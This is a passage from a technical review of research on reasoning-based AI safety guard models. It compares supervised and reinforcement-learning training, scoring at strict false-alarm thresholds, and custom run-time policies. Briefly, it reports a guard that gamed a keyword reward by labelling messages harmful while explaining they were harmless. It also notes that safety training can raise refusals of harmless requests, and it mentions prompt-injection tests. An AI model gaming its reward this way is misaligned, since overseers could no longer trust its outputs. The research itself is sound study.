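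The first term trains the direct verdict, and the second trains an explanation of it. *YuFeng-XGuard* argues that this objective steers the model toward verdicts it can justify. During SFT, however, the explanation comes after the training label rather than the guard's own verdict, so the loss doesn't directly penalise a verdict that the guard can't justify. As with ThinkGuard, the explanations can improve the verdict only by changing weights that both tasks share.

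For the RL test, the researchers used 2 million training items to train one version with SFT and another with SFT followed by GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same item. An attempt received 0.5 for the right safety status and 0.5 for the right category, and lost 0.2 if its format was wrong. The reward did not depend on the content of the explanation, so the model could find any reasoning that led to the right labels.

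They then ran both versions in two output orders. The table gives F1 in percent. The "safe completion" sets test whether a guard lets constructive answers through.

| Test | SFT: verdict first | SFT: reasoning first | SFT + GRPO: verdict first | SFT + GRPO: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.5 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Responses | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.3 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
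| Multilingual responses | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Attack prompts | 93.7 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| Attack responses | 83.8 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Safe completion, prompts | 89.3 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| Safe completion, responses | 53.9 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Average | 79.3 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 80.2 |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, putting the reasoning before the verdict gave a lower F1 than putting the verdict first on all eight tests. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the reason-first average by 2.2 points and the verdict-first average by only 0.4. This put reason-first ahead by half a point on average, mostly because of its lead on multilingual prompts. On the other seven tests, its lead averaged 0.2 points.

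The researchers conclude that GRPO aligned the guard's reasoning with correct verdicts. A simpler possible explanation is that SFT had taught the guard to give its verdict first, and GRPO helped mainly by giving it practice at reasoning first. The researchers did not test this by running a second round of SFT with the explanations placed first. They also do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

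Alibaba left RL out of the released model because it wanted fast, direct verdicts, which GRPO had barely improved. The released guard, trained by SFT on the full dataset, scores 82.8% on prompts and 85.7% on responses, about 3 and 5 points above the GRPO version's direct verdicts. If the benchmarks and thresholds were the same, adding data helped more than adding RL.

### NVIDIA's negative result

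Sreedhar and colleagues also tried GRPO, rewarding correct labels for prompts and responses. None of their RL-trained guards matched the guards trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The RL-trained guards tended to miss more harmful items, so the researchers tried different penalties for misses and false alarms. They also varied the learning rate, the sampling temperature, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the number of attempts per item (from 4 to 16).

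Their best run used only difficult items. To find these, they had a trained guard classify each item in the WildGuardMix training set four times. It was right all four times on 85% of the items. They counted an item as difficult if the guard got it right two or three times, a range chosen to separate hard items from mislabelled ones. They then applied GRPO to a guard already trained on 5,000 traces. F1 rose by about a point on JailbreakBench responses but fell by one to two points on every other task, and the average fell by 1.1%.

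Difficult items were slightly useful for SFT. Average F1 rose from 84.1% to 84.8% when the researchers added extra copies of these items to the full training set and ran a second round of SFT. Neither change is large compared with the variation between training runs. No GRPO setting beat SFT, which is more convincing than a negative result from a single run. But the runs lasted only four to eight hours, and longer training might have done better.

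### RSafe and RL without distilled traces

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, skipped distillation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of 18 harm categories, told it to reason step by step, and trained it with GRPO on about 10,000 public items, half of them harmful. The reward for one attempt was

reward = α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy

Here, format is 1 if the reasoning and answer are properly separated, and accuracy is 1 if the format is right and the verdict matches the label. The table compares the F1 scores, in percent, of RSafe and two controls.

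| Test set | No RL | No reasoning | RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.8 | 65.2 | 72.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.8 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Aegis | 81.9 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.0 | 84.6 | 92.1 |
| BeaverTails | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| XSTest responses | 37.4 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 71.5 | 81.8 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the guard needs both RL and reasoning. However, they did not train the same model on the same labels with SFT. The model without RL had no guard training at all, so its 12-point deficit shows the value of safety training in general. XSTest accounts for 7 of those points. RSafe's training data included harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones, and these may have prepared it for XSTest. On OpenAI Moderation, which was not in the training data, RL added only 0.6 points.

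RSafe's average is close to the 82.1% that the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored on the same sets after training on more than ten times as many items. This suggests that RL can make good use of limited data. SFT can too, since Sreedhar and colleagues' guard reached its full accuracy with 5,000 traces.

The researchers tested RSafe on unfamiliar harms using WildGuardTest, whose categories differ from those RSafe was trained on. RSafe and Llama Guard both scored 77.2% overall. RSafe scored higher on adversarial prompts (66.8% against 60.9%) and Llama Guard on ordinary ones (87.2% against 84.5%). Giving RSafe the test set's categories raised its overall score to 82.3%. The researchers didn't run the untrained model or an SFT version on this test, so the results don't show how much of RSafe's generalisation came from RL.

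### GSPR and a small SFT stage before RL

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, used a broader reward and ran more controls. Their training set had about 49,000 items from 19 taxonomies, and each input listed the rules that applied to it. Before RL, they gave the model a short "cold start", meaning SFT on 1,383 traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written after seeing the correct labels. The GRPO reward was

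reward = format × (0.55 × verdict + 0.45 × category)

The verdict and category each score 1 if correct and 0 if not. The format score is 0 if the output is badly structured, mixes languages or is heavily repetitive, and 0.5 if it is properly structured but has too much text after the reasoning.

On test data from familiar taxonomies, GRPO raised verdict accuracy over the cold start from 81.9% to 85.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 82.7% to 86.4% for Qwen3-8B. These gains of nearly four points are the largest reported over an SFT control in these studies. But the control learned from 1,383 items, while the RL version also had access to the labels of all 49,000.

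A fairer comparison used four test sets with unfamiliar taxonomies. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, averaged over the four sets.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Verdict F1 | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| SFT on the cold-start traces | 90.2 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| SFT on the full training set | 91.8 | 76.3 | 62.2 |
| GRPO, no cold start | 91.0 | 77.8 | 56.1 |
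| PPO, no cold start | 93.5 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
| Cold start, then GRPO | 92.8 | 77.9 | 79.7 |

Li and colleagues cite the better results of PPO and GRPO over full SFT as evidence that RL is necessary. But in their comparison, only GRPO had the cold start. Without it, GRPO was slightly less accurate than SFT on verdicts and clearly worse on categories, though its F1 was 1.5 points higher. PPO, the older RL method, beat SFT on all three measures without a cold start. This is the study's best evidence that RL itself helped, although each method was run only once.

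The gain also depended on the base model. Qwen3-8B can already reason at length, and it reached 92.7% verdict accuracy on the unfamiliar taxonomies without guard training. The full GSPR method raised this only to 93.1%, and average F1 fell from 80.4% to 80.1%. When Li and colleagues applied RSafe's method to Qwen3-8B with their own data, accuracy fell to 91.8%. On familiar taxonomies, RSafe's method added nearly six points to Qwen2.5-7B but only a tenth of a point to Qwen3-8B.

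RL made the reasoning much shorter. Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 291 words per response after the cold start and 34 after GRPO. Qwen3-8B went from 375 words to 78. When the reward covered only the verdict and basic format, Qwen3-8B instead wrote 1,374 words on average and mixed English and Chinese in 32% of its outputs. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a reward for answers that are both concise and correct. This reward shortened a guard's outputs to about 177 tokens while keeping its performance strong. For an operator who wants a guard to write out its reasoning, shorter outputs may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

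### Why a two-way verdict may give a weak signal

*RePolicy* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, reports a similar pattern. SFT raised the guard's F1 on unsafe behaviour from 58.5% to 87.0%, and GRPO then raised it only to 88.2%. GRPO improved the guard's scores on five of six benchmarks but lowered its score on the sixth from 72.2% to 62.8%.

The form of the reward may explain why RL adds so little. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and none of these experiments isolates the reward's effect. A reward for the verdict alone favours sound reasoning on average, but many guesses earn it too. If half of a guard's attempts are soundly reasoned and right 95% of the time, and the other half are guesses that are right 50% of the time, about a third of the rewarded attempts are guesses. If guesses were right only 5% of the time, that share would be one in twenty.

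Much of the training would then reinforce text unrelated to the right answer. Li and colleagues give an example from RSafe's method, in which a chatbot explains how to train a timid dog to be aggressive. The guard writes that such training could injure people and might break animal welfare laws, then rules the response safe. A trace this muddled would have earned the full reward on a harmless item, where "safe" is the right answer.

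Two students who checked GSPR's outputs found less of a problem. They read 80 correct verdicts on OpenAI Moderation prompts and agreed that the reasoning was valid in 74. Among 80 wrong verdicts, the reasoning contradicted the verdict in 10. So a trained guard may rarely give poor reasoning for a correct verdict, at least when its reasoning is only a sentence or two long. The check doesn't show how often this happened during training, when the reward was shaping the model.

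Items that the guard always judges correctly are another problem, because the model learns nothing from GRPO when all the attempts at an item earn the same reward. In Sreedhar and colleagues' data, 85% of items were judged correctly in all four attempts. At that rate, at most about 19 items in a batch of 128 would affect the model through the verdict reward. Larger groups help because they are more likely to include a mistake, but they require more attempts. If a guard classifies an item correctly 95% of the time, all the attempts will be right in 81% of groups of four but in only 44% of groups of 16, which take four times as many attempts.

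Another remedy is to focus the computation on items that the guard finds hard. *C-Instrument* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's reasoning guard with GRPO and dropping any group whose attempts all agree. The training prompts come in pairs on the same topic, such as a request to explain how to license a song for a film and a request for a way to get a paid song without a licence. A guard that reacts only to the topic will get one of each pair wrong.

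But a lack of varied attempts can't fully explain the NVIDIA result, since Sreedhar and colleagues' best run used items on which the guard was inconsistent, and average F1 still fell. Those items may have had less reliable labels. A guard is often inconsistent on a message because annotators would disagree about it too, and if the label is wrong, GRPO rewards the wrong verdict. *MobileGrail* (2026), which trains a guard for agents that operate phones, discards items on which the teacher disagrees with the label during SFT, but keeps them during RL, which needs no teacher. Some of those items will be hard cases the guard can learn from, and others will be mislabelled.

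### Whether richer rewards help

Rewarding the category as well as the verdict makes a guess less likely to get full reward. If a taxonomy has 14 categories, a guard that guesses both at random will get a harmful item fully right about once in 28 attempts. But on harmless items the category reward adds almost nothing, because a guard that correctly answers "safe" has also given the only valid category. YuFeng-XGuard and GSPR both have this limitation, so each gives a lucky "safe" the same reward as a well-reasoned one.

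Li and colleagues tested how much the category reward matters by varying its weight while training Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets:

| Weight on verdict | Weight on category | Verdict accuracy (%) | Category accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 87.0 | 72.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 87.1 | 78.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 86.3 | 77.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 86.3 | 78.7 |

Even a small weight on the category raised category accuracy by about six points, but no setting improved verdict accuracy by more than a tenth of a point. If guessing were the main obstacle to better verdicts, the extra information should have helped more. This counts against the weak-signal argument, although all these guards had a cold start that may already have taught them to apply the categories.

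Other researchers reward the reasoning itself. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model that grades the whole trace against criteria drawn from the moderation policy. The paper reports that combining this grade with rewards for accuracy, format and length made the models considerably more faithful and consistent, and that models trained only with RL on a few hundred examples often matched or beat SFT models trained on tens of thousands. This result is much more favourable to RL than NVIDIA's. Prior SFT may explain the difference, since the paper found that extensive SFT restricts what a model tries during later RL. YuFeng-XGuard had SFT on 2 million items before GRPO, while GSPR had it on fewer than 1,400.

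Richer rewards also give a model more to exploit. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes how a guard rewarded for matching keywords could label a message "harmful", explain that it was harmless, and still score well. The researchers instead had a language model compare the whole output with the correct answer. They also found that when the harmless items used for RL resembled those used for SFT, the guard earned nearly perfect rewards in training but became less accurate on new harmless items. Alibaba's experiment used the same items for both stages, which may have limited what GRPO could add.

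### RL for an assistant's own behaviour

RL has a better record when the aim is to make a chatbot behave safely. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT and RL on reasoning models that answer users directly. SFT used STAR-1, a set of safety prompts with reasoning traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1. RL used the same prompts without the traces, and a separate reward model scored each response. The table includes two safety benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1, and two reasoning tests, scored in percent.

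| Model and training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| with SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| with RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| with SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| with RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL produced better safety scores than SFT for both models, leading by 0.07 on AIR-Bench each time. It also did better on three of the four reasoning results. SFT's results depended heavily on how well the traces matched the model. Training on STAR-1 raised the R1 student's AttaQ score by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Training Qwen3-8B on another dataset, SafeChain, lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.49. In RL, a model learns from its own responses, so it doesn't have to imitate another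 model's style.

Jia and colleagues also examined words such as "wait" and "but", where a reasoning model may change direction. They gave the original R1 student and its two trained versions the same text and measured the entropy of the next-word prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain. On harmful prompts, average entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 with SFT and to 0.09 with RL. On mathematics, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 with SFT but only to 3.00 with RL. This fits their view that RL makes the model more decisive about harmful requests while leaving it free to explore different solutions to hard problems.

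AIR-Bench counts refusals of risky requests, and neither safety benchmark checks whether a model also refuses harmless ones. Ri and colleagues found that safety training can greatly increase both kinds of refusal, so some of RL's lead in the safety scores may come from refusing more requests overall. RL training also used the reward model's judgment of each response, which the SFT models didn't receive.

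Even if the advantage is real, it may not extend to guards. RL can train a chatbot to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful, but a guard's mistakes are mostly in recognising harm. The reward is also more informative for a chatbot, because a reward model can score one refusal above another or give partial credit to a cautious answer. A guard rewarded only for the right label gets the same score for every correct verdict.

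## Average accuracy and recall at a low false-alarm rate

Most comparisons so far use F1 or accuracy at each guard's default threshold, on test sets with many harmful items. A chatbot's real traffic is mostly harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Chegini and colleagues at Apple therefore measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate as well as accuracy. They found that reasoning usually raised accuracy but lowered recall at that rate, sometimes by more than half.

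### Switching reasoning on and off

The study covered two tasks. One was safety classification, on nine sets of prompts and responses that Liu and colleagues had used for GuardReasoner. The other was hallucination detection, in which a model reads a question, a source text and an answer, and judges whether the source supports the answer. The researchers tested three groups of models:

- **Ordinary language models** were Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. One prompt asked for a classification alone, and another asked for reasoning first.
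- **Reasoning models** were QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. These reason by default, so the researchers turned reasoning off by starting the output with an empty pair of thinking tags.
- **Fine-tuned classifiers** were Llama 3 8B, which the researchers trained on GuardReasoner's data, and two existing hallucination detectors, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

In both modes, the score was the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe" at the verdict token.

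The paper describes only one training run for the Llama guard, on data that included traces. The guard's direct answers therefore seem to come from a model that was trained on traces but answered without writing one. If so, the comparison measures the effect of writing out a trace, not the effect of training on traces.

### The cost of a strict threshold

The table shows the Llama guard's results on the safety sets, in percent.

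| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6 | 76.9 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0 | 62.6 |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 3.7 | 19.8 |

Suppose an operator screens a million prompts, of which 1% are harmful. At its default threshold, the guard with reasoning flagged 15.3% of harmless items and caught 76.9% of harmful ones. At those rates, it would catch 7,690 of the 10,000 harmful prompts but raise about 151,000 false alarms. Limiting the FPR to 1% would reduce the false alarms to about 9,900, and the guard would then catch 1,380 harmful prompts with reasoning or 4,000 without it.

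The other models show the same pattern on safety data. These are averages in percent, weighted by the size of each test set:

| Model | Accuracy: reasoning | Accuracy: direct | Recall at 1% FPR: reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
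| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| R1 student, 32B | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

Reasoning reduced recall at 1% FPR for all eight of these models, while its effect on accuracy was mixed and often less than a percentage point. QwQ-32B's recall also depended on the prompt. When asked to state its confidence along with its verdict, the model had a recall of 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

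Recall at 1% FPR can be unstable on a small test set. XSTest has roughly 370 harmless responses, so the limit allows only three false alarms, and recall can drop to zero if four harmless responses get the top score. The fine-tuned Llama guard's recall on XSTest was 0% with reasoning and 78.2% without. Averages over nine sets are steadier, and reasoning shifts them in the same direction across models, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

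### Whether accuracy really improved

Part of the accuracy gain from reasoning comes from where the default threshold falls. On OpenAI Moderation, the fine-tuned Llama guard was 81.4% accurate with reasoning and 66.6% without it, but its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.921 with reasoning and 0.950 without. The scores produced without reasoning ranked the items better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them. An operator could fix that by moving the threshold, without adding reasoning.

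Average AUROC on the safety sets was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine models, counting the fine-tuned guard. For the other two, the averages with and without reasoning differed by at most 0.003. The same problem could affect the F1 comparisons in other studies, because F1 also depends on the threshold.

Chegini and colleagues describe a trade-off in which reasoning does worse than direct answers at strict thresholds but better once an operator can accept more false alarms. Their hallucination results fit this description. QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) was 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without, but at 5% FPR it was 69.1% with reasoning and 65.6% without. On safety data, direct answers still had higher average recall at 5% FPR for every model, and reasoning did not have higher recall for the five ordinary models even at 15%. The study therefore gives little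 evidence that reasoning has a benefit for moderation that would offset its lower recall at strict thresholds.

### How a chain makes errors confident

To see where the loss comes from, the researchers stopped a model after each token of its reasoning and measured the probability it gave to "Unsafe". In one example from ToxicChat, Llama 3 8B initially gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Averaged over all false alarms, the probability rose steadily to nearly 100% in both tasks. Some rise was inevitable because the average includes only items the model ended up flagging, but it didn't have to get that high.

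Reasoning can remove many false alarms and still reduce recall at a low false-alarm rate. At the default threshold, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, which left 453 false alarms. If these remaining errors have scores near 1, raising the threshold enough to remove them also removes correct flags.

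The formula for a reasoning guard helps to explain the difference. Over all the traces r that a model might write for input x, the probability of a verdict y is

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) P(y | x, r)

A guard that writes one trace uses only P(y | x, r) for that trace. Suppose that 30% of a model's traces for an ambiguous message would end in "unsafe" and the rest in "safe", each with near-certainty. The sum over traces is about 0.3, which is a useful measure of uncertainty. A single trace gives a score near 0 or near 1, which hides that uncertainty. A direct answer may not equal the sum, but it can still reflect the uncertainty because it isn't conditioned on a single trace.

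*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports the same effect outside moderation, in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when it improved accuracy. As a trace settles on a conclusion, the answer becomes easy to predict from the preceding text, so its probability reflects agreement with the trace more than the chance of being right. In one example, a model answered 3 inches where the correct length was 2, and its confidence rose as the reasoning approached the wrong answer. Trace length alone doesn't explain the effect, since longer traces tended to go with lower confidence.

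Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*) asked language models to score chatbot responses from 1 to 9. Reasoning before scoring narrowed the spread of probability over the nine scores, which matters most to someone who uses the whole distribution. On the benchmark RewardBench, with responses scored one at a time, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points using the mean score, but by only 1.4 points using the most likely score.

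Training on reasoning traces may make the problem worse. At 1% FPR, the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had higher recall than the original when it answered directly (40.0% against 31.8%) but much lower recall when it reasoned (13.8% against 29.5%). One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote GuardReasoner's traces to support known labels. Because every training trace ends in the correct verdict, the guard may learn to assign high confidence to whatever verdict its reasoning reaches. Chegini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

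### LeanGuard at a strict threshold

Na found a similar gap in June 2026. At 1% FPR, the label-only encoder LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard trained on the same data. To close this gap, the reasoning guard needs to rank items better. Rescaling its scores without changing their order may improve calibration, but it leaves recall at a given FPR unchanged.

The guards' different base models may explain part of the gap, and Na notes that the result also depends on the method for extracting a score from the reasoning guard. A fairer test would use the matched pair of Llama guards from the same study, but Na compares those only on F1. Chegini and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence about the effect of reasoning because it uses the same models in both modes.

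*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na's follow-up on guards for text and images, found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters were at 0 or 1. With so many items tied at the top, a threshold has to include nearly all of them or none, and the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at 1% FPR. This supports the earlier finding, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same researcher.

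The label-only guard in that study had more useful scores. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when the least certain half of its classifications was excluded. Na suggests sending the uncertain items to a slower reasoning guard or a human moderator, but the study doesn't test whether a reasoning guard would classify them more accurately.

### Where reasoning still wins

CovidQA, a hallucination dataset of questions about the coronavirus, is the clearest exception. QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers at the default threshold, so few false alarms had to be removed to meet the 1% limit, and confident errors had little effect on recall.

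The benefit depended on the model as well as the dataset, since Lynx-8B did worse on CovidQA with reasoning (57.4%) than without (68.8%). There were exceptions in moderation too, such as K2-Think, whose recall on the Aegis safety set was 40.9% with reasoning and 28.4% without. Chegini and colleagues changed "Can Hurt" in the title to "Hurts" when they published the study in March 2026, but the original wording fits these exceptions better.

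A reasoning guard could therefore do well at a strict threshold if its false-alarm rate were already very low. The fine-tuned Llama guard's rate was much higher, at 15.3%.

### Combining the two modes

The researchers' most successful remedy was to run a model both with and without reasoning and average the two scores. If two messages both score 0.99 with reasoning but score 0.90 and 0.20 without it, their averages are 0.945 and 0.595, so they are no longer tied. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone.

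The gain was smaller in moderation. These are simple averages over the five ordinary language models, in percent:

| Score | Accuracy | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 77.2 | 21.8 |
| Direct | 74.6 | 31.1 |
| Average of both | 77.9 | 30.6 |

Averaging kept the higher accuracy of reasoning and nearly all the recall of direct answers. But it requires generating the full reasoning as well as a direct answer, and its recall at 1% FPR is no higher than that of the direct answer alone. If a better threshold could make direct answers as accurate as reasoning, there would be little reason to run both.

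### Asking for certainty

A second remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least a certain percentage sure. When the required confidence was 90%, recall on ToxicChat at 1% FPR rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Direct answers still did better overall, although the instruction had less effect on them, perhaps because a model that reasons can take the requirement into account as it writes.

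An operator could instead ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and use that number as the score. This worked worse than token probabilities. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% FPR was 15.5% using stated confidence and 16.8% using token probabilities under the same prompt. Without reasoning, the figures were 10.0% and 30.6%. Recall using stated confidence was zero on four of the nine safety sets with reasoning and on five without.

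The stated numbers ranked items much as the token probabilities did, with an average rank correlation above 0.8 in both modes. But they were too coarse for a strict threshold. If a model gives its highest number to 5% of harmless messages, no threshold can flag just 1% of them.

### Averaging over several chains

Averaging the scores from several chains for the same message could restore some of the uncertainty that a single chain removes. Suppose that 3% of the chains for each harmless message end in a confident "unsafe", compared with 90% of the chains for each harmful one. With one chain per message, 3% of harmless messages get the top score, so a guard limited to 1% FPR can't flag everything with that score. With ten chains, harmless messages rarely average above 0.3 and most harmful ones average 0.8 or more, so a threshold between those values separates the two groups well.

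Welch and colleagues' results support this idea. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share that agreed with the majority. This share remained a reliable sign of correctness when the models reasoned, even though token probabilities became less reliable.

Averaging helps much less if most chains for a message make the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with and without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so majority voting remained useful overall. Weighting the votes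 by confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

A guard has only two verdicts, so its wrong answers to a message always match. Averaging over several chains can correct an error caused by one unlucky chain, but not an error that recurs every time. Na found that new chains rarely change a guard's verdict, which suggests that many errors recur. If the fine-tuned Llama guard were as consistent, most of its false alarms would appear in most of its chains and would still score high after averaging. None of these studies measures a text guard's recall at 1% FPR after averaging over several chains, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

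A cheaper option is to do the averaging during training. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, trained models to choose among given answers in a single pass. Their teacher model gave one set of probabilities directly, q_direct, and another after reasoning, q_think. The student learned to match

q = ½ (q_think + q_direct) if the teacher's highest direct probability is below 0.8

q = q_direct otherwise

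So the student learns from the teacher's reasoning mainly on questions where the teacher is unsure, and it learns probabilities instead of a single verdict. The student then trained further with other teachers. The resulting 27-billion-parameter model took 93 milliseconds per decision on a general benchmark, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points.

That figure averages over all predictions, whereas recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few harmless items with the highest scores. The contribution of reasoning is also unclear. Replacing plain labels with the teachers' probabilities raised accuracy from 88.4% to 89.2% in a single run, but only one of the several teachers reasoned.

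## Fixed safety rules and rules supplied at run time

Most of the guards discussed so far judged messages by the same harm categories in training and testing. Many operators have their own rules. A bank may forbid its chatbot to give tax advice, and a shop may ban listings that a general safety taxonomy would allow. Operators can supply these rules as a run-time policy, but the guard then has to apply rules that its training labels never covered. Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning raised F1 by 0.9 points on fixed taxonomies and by more than three times as much on run-time policies.

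### Why changing rules might call for reasoning

With fixed categories, a guard estimates P(y | x), the probability of verdict y given message x, and training can store this relation in the model's weights. When a policy π is supplied at run time, the guard estimates P(y | x, π) instead. The same message can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so the guard has to work out the verdict from both the message and the policy.

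A game studio might let fictional characters insult each other, slurs included, but ban insults aimed at real players. A user asks for a line in which an orc captain uses a slur against a half-elf prisoner. The guard has to find the rule about insults, establish that the speaker and the target are both fictional, and conclude that the policy allows the line. If its training labels marked slurs as harmful, it may flag the line anyway. Writing "the target is a fictional character, and the policy allows this" before the verdict could help it follow the policy. If the user then asks for the same slur to send to a real opponent, the verdict should be "unsafe".

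The guard may not need to write out its reasoning, since it could compare a message with many separate rules in a single pass. Extra reasoning steps should matter more when the rules depend on one another, such as when an exception to a ban applies only if another condition holds.

### Custom policies in the NVIDIA study

Sreedhar and colleagues tested their guards on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a chatbot's input. CoSA has five scenarios with unusual norms, such as a game that allows slurs or a film setting that allows graphic descriptions. CoSA's policies can contradict the taxonomy the guards learned in training.

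The guards are the same Llama 3.1 8B models that the researchers compared on fixed taxonomies. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Training and output | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Full traces | 87.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| One-sentence traces | 87.6 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| Dual-mode, answering directly | 87.7 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Dual-mode, writing its reasoning | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

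Full reasoning added 3.3 points overall, nearly all of it on CoSA. The largest gain was in the game scenario, where F1 rose from 72.0% to 86.5%. On DynaGuardrail, whose rules overlap more with the training taxonomy, the gain was half a point. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a guard model rely less on the rules it learned in training.

The dual-mode guard separates the effect of training on traces from the effect of writing them. On CoSA, training on traces added 1.4 points over labels alone, and writing out the reasoning added another 3.3, though it had added nothing for this model on fixed taxonomies. One-sentence traces had matched full traces on fixed taxonomies but fell 4.5 points short on CoSA. A single sentence may be too short to state the rule, the relevant fact and why the usual verdict doesn't apply.

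CoSA is small, however. Several guards score exactly 94.4% or 97.3% in its language scenario, which suggests that the scenario has only about 18 harmful items. One changed verdict could move its F1 by nearly three points. The guard trained on full traces had a standard deviation of 2.0 points in its CoSA average over four repetitions, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.4 points. However, the researchers did not repeat the training.

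The gain also nearly disappeared with a different base model. For Gemma-3-4B, F1 was 83.1% with labels only and 83.4% with full reasoning. Reasoning raised its CoSA score by 1.9 points but lowered its DynaGuardrail score by 1.4, mainly because F1 on the ban on tax advice fell from 87.4% to 74.5%. On fixed taxonomies, Gemma had gained more from reasoning than Llama had, so where reasoning helps most depends on the base model.

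General reasoning skill is not enough to overcome learned habits. DeepSeek's R1-distilled Llama model, which had no guard training, scored 84.9% on DynaGuardrail, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary Llama model, but both scored 82.2% on CoSA.

More varied training data helped about as much as longer reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues added conversations from a dataset in which a chatbot must follow instructions about which topics are allowed and which are forbidden. This raised the overall F1 of the guard with one-sentence traces from 85.4% to 87.6%, almost the score of the guard with full traces. For a guard trained on 5,000 full traces, it raised F1 from 87.1% to 89.3%. They did not add these conversations to the label-only guard's training, so they can't tell how much training on changing rules would have narrowed the original gap.

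### Training on changed rules

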